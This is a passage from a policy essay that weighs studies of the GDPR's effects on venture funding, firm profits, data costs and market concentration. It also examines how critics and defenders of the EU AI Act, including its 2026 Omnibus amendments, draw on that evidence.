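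The current version of the group's follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), deals with the problem more thoroughly. It uses a triple-difference design, which also compares industries that rely heavily on data with industries that do not. Suppose that funding rounds in data-heavy industries fall by 10% in Europe and rise by 20% in America, while rounds in other industries stay level in Europe and rise by 15% in America. The data-heavy industries have done 10 points worse than the others in Europe and 5 points better in America, so the estimated effect is a fall of 15 points. An American boom or a European shock that affected all industries equally would cancel out, but a boom confined to American data companies would still distort the estimate.

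With this method, they find a 19.2% relative fall in rounds that involved US investors but no EU investors in the more exposed European industries. This figure doesn't measure the fall in all European venture funding, because a round leaves the category if a European investor joins as well as if the American investor stays away. In the June 2025 version, which has the same title, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that joint deals between EU and US investors became about 37% more likely after the GDPR. Some of the missing rounds may therefore have gone ahead with a European partner.

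The June version also found that deals led by US investors fell by 20.63% relative to the United States, while the 12.98% fall in deals led by EU investors was not statistically significant. American investors seem to have become more cautious about investing in Europe, and a European partner who knows the regulators is a natural remedy. The withdrawal lessened over time, according to the NBER summary.

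Wagman disclosed support from Data Catalyst and the NET Institute for the 2018 paper, and Wagman and Jia disclosed support from Data Catalyst in the June 2025 version. Funding does not make an estimate wrong, but almost all of this evidence comes from one group of researchers using the same two databases. An independent replication would be more useful than another version.

### Why the estimates of lost profit differ

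Two estimates of lost profits, about 8% and 2.1%, come from successive versions of one project funded by the bank Citi. The working paper, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), compared companies in industries that sell much of their output to the EU with companies in industries that sell little there, before and after 2018. Across 61 countries, profits fell by 8% and sales by 2% at companies in the industries that sell more to the EU.

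In the journal article, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024), Frey and Presidente changed the measure of exposure to count only sales to consumers, because sales between businesses involve less personal data. They also removed EU companies from the main sample, to guard against other shocks to the European economy, and added controls for industry trends and European demand. With these changes, the estimated effect across all industries was a fall in profits of about 1.2%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

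The 2.1% applies only to information and communication technology. It is the fall in profits associated with an exposure one standard deviation higher, not the average loss of a technology company. It is also not a more cautious estimate of the 8%, because the counterpart of the 8% is the all-industry result, and the stricter method did not reproduce it.

The effect on technology companies' profits was probably temporary. It first appeared in 2017, when companies were preparing for the law, and was no longer statistically significant from 2019. However, the sample also shrank by about half that year, which makes any effect harder to detect. Sales did not fall. Exceptional expenses rose while ordinary operating expenses did not, which suggests one-off spending on new systems. Frey and Presidente caution that the link between the GDPR and profits may not be causal.

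For market concentration, the difference between small and large companies matters more than the average. Chen and colleagues found that small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average company, while large ones such as Google and Facebook had no significant loss. In the later article, Frey and Presidente found that small companies did worse when size was measured by employees or assets, but not by sales. Their database covers large and old companies best, and they used only companies with patents, so the smallest businesses are mostly missing. These results give modest support to the view that the GDPR hurt small companies more than large ones.

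### The cost of keeping data

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a large cloud-computing provider's monthly records of its customers' data storage and processing from 2015 to 2021. It compares companies that operate only within the EU with similar companies that operate only within the United States. Two years after the GDPR, the EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than expected from the comparison with the American companies.

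They then estimated how much the price of data would have to rise for a company to cut back that far, given how it combines storage with processing. The February 2026 revision puts the increase at 22%, up from 20% in an earlier version. This is the price increase that would have had the same effect as the GDPR's requirements for security, record-keeping and deletion, together with the risk of a fine. It is not a rise in companies' actual bills. The estimate was highest for software companies, at 28%, and lowest for manufacturers, at 15%.

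Data is a small part of most companies' spending, though, so the same increase raised total production costs by about 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. Still, Demirer and colleagues estimate that it cost EU companies in the industries they studied a total of €18.1 billion a year.

The cost of data rose less for companies with more employees, an advantage for large firms that the fixed-cost theory does not predict. The estimate covers only costs that grow with the amount of data. Fixed costs, such as a lawyer's fee or the salary of a data protection officer, would widen the gap. But the study excludes multinationals, so it cannot show how Google's or Facebook's costs changed compared with those of their smaller rivals.

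## How critics and defenders of the AI Act use the record

Critics of the AI Act and some of its defenders agree that rules can burden small firms more than large ones. They disagree about how much the GDPR did this, whether it explains Europe's weakness in technology, and whether a law about AI products would have the same effect.

### The AI Act and its timetable

The GDPR covers almost every organisation that holds personal data, while duties under the AI Act depend mainly on what an AI system is for. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. Software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers counts as high-risk. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, and most face few duties or none.

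The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, keep logs, inform buyers and provide for human oversight. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission and reduce any systemic risks.

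The EU has already amended the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules and took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline, as the law firm's note Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
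| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed areas such as education and hiring |
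| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Standards matter because the law presumes that a company following them complies. By October 2026, Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the standards due for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated.

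The Omnibus also gives more relief to smaller firms. All small and medium-sized makers of high-risk systems may now use simplified quality management, which the Act had offered only to the smallest. Several other concessions now extend to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category. The Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, whereas the GDPR uses the higher.

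### The critics and their figures

Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, relies heavily on the GDPR studies in an essay for the blog Silicon Continent. Garicano cites the 17% rise in vendor concentration, Google's gains in market share, the loss of a third of apps and half of new ones, and the 26.1% fall in European venture deals relative to America. Garicano concludes that the GDPR raised fixed costs, made size an advantage and helped the two companies that regulators most wanted to restrain.

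These figures match the studies, and Garicano acknowledges the rebound of late 2018, writing that the effects "lessened over time" but persisted in the category that mattered most to regulators. "Lessened" understates the rebound, which brought the index back to within 1% of its starting level. The effect that persisted was a 6% rise in the advertising category. Garicano also omits the size of the increase that Peukert and colleagues found, 1.7%, and attributes the app exits to the GDPR without mentioning that Google itself removed apps.

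Two of the citations are wrong or confused. Garicano credits Aridor and colleagues with "similar effects" on concentration, which their study of one travel company did not measure. The essay also says that deals for consumer-facing ventures fell by up to 17.6%, and that these ventures were hit harder than those that sell to businesses. These claims cannot both be true if deals fell by 26.1% overall. The 2018 working paper gave 17.6% as its estimate for all EU technology ventures, so the essay probably misapplies that figure to consumer-facing ones.

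Garicano compares compliance to a $1 million cookie machine that Google can afford and a local bakery cannot. But the same essay cites a survey in which costs ranged from $1.3 million for small companies to $70 million for larger ones, which suggests that costs also rise substantially with size. Compliance can still take a larger share of a small company's revenue if revenue grows faster than costs as companies get larger.

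Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave this case political weight in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. In the passage Garicano quotes, Draghi argues that limits on storing and processing data "hinder the creation of large, integrated data sets for training AI models". This claim is about the GDPR's direct effect on AI companies, so it would still apply if the EU repealed the AI Act, and it does not depend on the two laws being similar.

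*Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, which Garicano wrote for Silicon Continent in September 2025, criticizes the AI Act itself and argues that the Act and the GDPR together will make Europe miss the AI transformation. Garicano cites a speech Draghi had recently given, in which he complained that the GDPR had raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American ones. The 20% figure matches an earlier version of the cloud-computing study, but it is not an increase in companies' bills, and the study estimated that total production costs rose by less than 1%.

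The main example in the essay is an American entrepreneur who builds software that adapts lessons to each child, and who told Garicano that it would soon be illegal in Europe. The Act allows such software but classes it as high-risk, so its maker would have to meet the duties for that category. Among educational uses, the Act bans only AI that infers pupils' emotions. The entrepreneur had still decided to stay out of Europe, and a mistaken belief about a complicated law can deter entry just as the law itself can.

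Garicano also notes that in 2024 American companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three. The Act's duties for such models did not yet apply, so the Act could have affected these figures only through companies' fear of it. In the same speech, Draghi called on the EU to suspend the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. The Omnibus granted a 16-month delay for the listed areas, with a fixed end date.

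Think-tank papers tend to stray further from the evidence. EPICENTER's *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), from a network of free-market institutes, attributes Europe's lag "largely" to overregulation and a risk-averse culture, and names the GDPR and the AI Act together. According to EPICENTER, the EU introduced nearly 100 technology laws and over 270 regulatory bodies in the past decade. But Draghi's similar figure for regulators, as Garicano quotes it, covers those active across the member states, regardless of who set them up or when.

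Bocconi University's *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid* treats the AI Act as adding to the burden of the GDPR, and cites Frey and Presidente as showing that the GDPR harmed firms' performance. Frey and Presidente found a fall in profits only in information and communication technology, and the fall was probably temporary.

American opponents of AI rules also cite the GDPR. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, from the Bay Area Council, a Californian business group, presents a study of AI patents, publications and companies as a lesson for the age of AI. It calls the finding that AI innovation diminished under the GDPR "simple". Luis Dau, who analysed more than 550,000 patents for the study, told Northeastern Global News that balancing the priorities involved is "much more nuanced and complex than it appears". The amount of innovation is also not a measure of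 market concentration.

### The reply that the evidence is narrow

In *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper prepared for an academic event, the French data protection authority, CNIL, makes the case for scepticism about the studies. It observes that most of the research concerns the digital economy or advertising technology, which depends more than usual on personal data. It argues that extending the results to manufacturing, traditional services or even other digital services would overestimate the cost of compliance. It adds that researchers often cannot separate the effects of the law from those of large private companies' actions, and gives Google's app store as an example.

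This is a fair objection to anyone who quotes the 17% as a general result, because a maker of exam software has little in common with an advertising exchange. But it does not apply to the venture studies or to the cloud-computing study, which estimated higher data costs for manufacturers as well as software companies.

CNIL's claim that people cannot complain of both high compliance costs and weak enforcement in the same country is weaker, because a company may pay for lawyers and consent tools out of fear of a fine that never comes. CNIL also cites Frey and Presidente as finding that technology firms in the EU lost "only" 2.1% of their profits, but that figure is not an average loss, and the main sample excluded EU companies. Bocconi and CNIL draw opposite lessons from this article, and neither describes its result correctly.

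CNIL enforces the GDPR in France and has a stake in the answer, but it lists big companies' advantage in complying with the rules among the main findings of the research. It also asks whether regulators should offset this advantage through an "asymmetric" approach.

Garicano also wants unequal treatment, with lighter rules for start-ups and researchers. That would address start-ups' legal bills, while tougher enforcement against Google would address its store of data, so neither remedy can replace the other.

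### Other causes of Europe's lag

The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that regulation is not the main reason for the technology gap between Europe and America. She acknowledges the gap, citing figures that put European companies at less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms and American companies at 73%.

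Bradford first points to Europe's divided market. Amazon began by selling books to a huge English-speaking public, and a European bookseller had no equivalent. European start-ups can often raise their first money at home but struggle to do so in later rounds, when they turn to American investors. Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage risk, and immigration policy does less to attract talent. In a summary of the article, Bradford notes that 55% of America's billion-dollar companies have an immigrant founder. Bradford also argues that rigid labour markets make European start-ups more cautious about generous pay.

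*Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, adds that Europe's share of world spending on high-tech research fell from 22% in 2003 to 18% in 2013, well before the GDPR applied. Bruegel also points to China, whose best models it estimates are about two months behind America's despite strict and frequently changing rules. The comparison shows that a strong AI industry can develop under heavy regulation, but China's industry might have done better without it.

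These arguments are convincing against EPICENTER's account, since a law enforced from 2018 cannot explain why Google and Facebook started in the United States. They are much less effective against the GDPR studies, because Europe's bankruptcy law and number of languages were the same in June 2018 as in April, and difference-in-differences removes constant differences between Europe and the United States. Capital markets are a partial exception, because deeper American markets may have contributed to the boom that makes Europe's venture figures look so poor.

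A weak European technology sector does not establish whether the GDPR concentrated markets within Europe. Bruegel accepts that regulation may favour concentration by placing disproportionate burdens on small companies. On this point, the Bruegel paper is closer to Garicano than its title suggests.

### The reply that the AI Act has a different design

On competition, the best argument for the Act is that it will barely affect most firms. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects most AI applications to face very few substantive duties, mainly about transparency. Only the high-risk rules could become a significant barrier to entry. Many of those rules set a goal, such as reducing risks as far as is reasonable, and let companies meet it with their own method or an official standard.

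Meyers concedes that the categories are crude. The rule that worried Garicano's entrepreneur classes all AI that evaluates learning outcomes as high-risk. Even if high-risk uses are a small minority of all AI applications, they may be everything an education start-up sells. An average across the whole economy would hide the effect on such a firm.

Investors also have to consider that the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list. Meyers warns that a company might spend heavily on a lightly regulated product, then lose the business case for it if the Commission reclassifies it as high-risk. A large company with many products can absorb such a loss more easily.

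Meyers also warns that the AI Act risks repeating a problem with the GDPR. The GDPR was supposed to give companies one set of rules, but authorities interpreted it differently across countries and sometimes within them. Member states are appointing different kinds of bodies to enforce the AI Act, and a data protection authority may read the same principle differently from a product safety authority. Each extra interpretation adds a fixed cost for a company that wants to expand abroad.

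The Omnibus addresses the problem only in part, and perhaps in a way that favours large firms. With some exceptions, it gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group provides both. A company that builds both a model and an assistant based on it would deal mainly with one regulator, while a start-up that builds an assistant on another company's model would generally remain under the national authorities.

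### Which mechanisms carry over

The four mechanisms that could have made the GDPR favour large firms do not apply equally to the AI Act. The compliance cost mechanism applies most clearly, to small makers of high-risk systems. Much of the work of risk management, documentation and assessment comes before a product's first sale, so a start-up that supplies 20 schools has far fewer customers to recover the cost from than a rival that supplies 2,000. Simplified quality management should narrow the gap, because large companies cannot use it. Missing standards widen it, because small firms without lawyers gain most from instructions they can follow.

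Business customers' preference for established suppliers may also carry over to the AI Act. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system has reason to worry about whether the seller has met its obligations, much as websites worried about their vendors in 2018. But conformity assessment could weaken this preference by giving an unknown company a way to prove that its product complies. Shared liability may also give buyers less reason to favor established suppliers than it did under the GDPR, because the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive. Which effect is larger will depend on whether buyers trust the assessment.

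The AI Act has no close counterpart to the consent mechanism. In Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker's model, the specialist website loses because each visitor must take the trouble to agree to its use of data. The AI Act may require a provider to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but it does not generally make them consent to each provider separately. The inconvenience to users, *d* in the model, is therefore close to zero, and the prediction about specialist entrants no longer follows.

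The advantage of owning data comes mainly from the GDPR, which still applies to AI companies. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) studied the law's effect on AI using patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021. It sorted AI technologies by how much data they need and compared applicants by their exposure to the EU market. After the GDPR, the more exposed applicants filed more patents for data-saving methods and fewer for data-intensive ones, and EU-based firms accounted for most of the change. The law also appears to have reduced AI patenting in the EU overall and strengthened established companies.

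CNIL cites this research to say that the net effect on AI patents may have been statistically insignificant, but the summary of the VoxEU column it refers to, *Redirecting AI* (2025), reports lower AI patenting in the EU. Concentration among AI patent holders was already increasing during the 2010s, so the GDPR can have caused only part of the increase. The data also end before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and patent counts exclude methods that companies keep secret. Above all, the research measures how a privacy law affected AI, so it supports Draghi's complaint about training data but doesn't estimate the effects of rules on AI systems.

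A size threshold can reverse the prediction that fixed compliance costs burden small firms most. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A compliance bill of $5 million would be less than 1% of revenue for any company covered, and smaller rivals would pay nothing. Such a law puts the cost on the firms that the GDPR is said to have protected, although it also gives companies just below the threshold a reason to stay there.

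The EU's stricter rules for general-purpose models depend on a model's capabilities rather than its owner's revenue. They will mostly apply to rich companies, because advanced models are expensive to train, but they would also apply to a small company that built one.

Computing costs already concentrate the market for the most advanced models, regardless of regulation. Bruegel puts private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 at $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and around $50 billion in EU countries. The cost of documenting a model is unlikely to determine which companies can enter a market that requires sums like these. A rise in concentration among model developers after August 2025 would therefore be weak evidence against the Act.

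The market for high-risk systems is the one to watch, because companies there are smaller and compliance is a larger share of their costs. No study can measure the high-risk rules in operation before December 2027, although companies may react in advance, as some did to the GDPR. Meyers reports that technology companies appear to have occasionally slowed or paused AI features in Europe at least partly because of the Act. For the first eight months, the high-risk rules will apply to makers of hiring or education software but not yet to makers of AI for regulated products, which will give researchers a comparison that the GDPR never offered.
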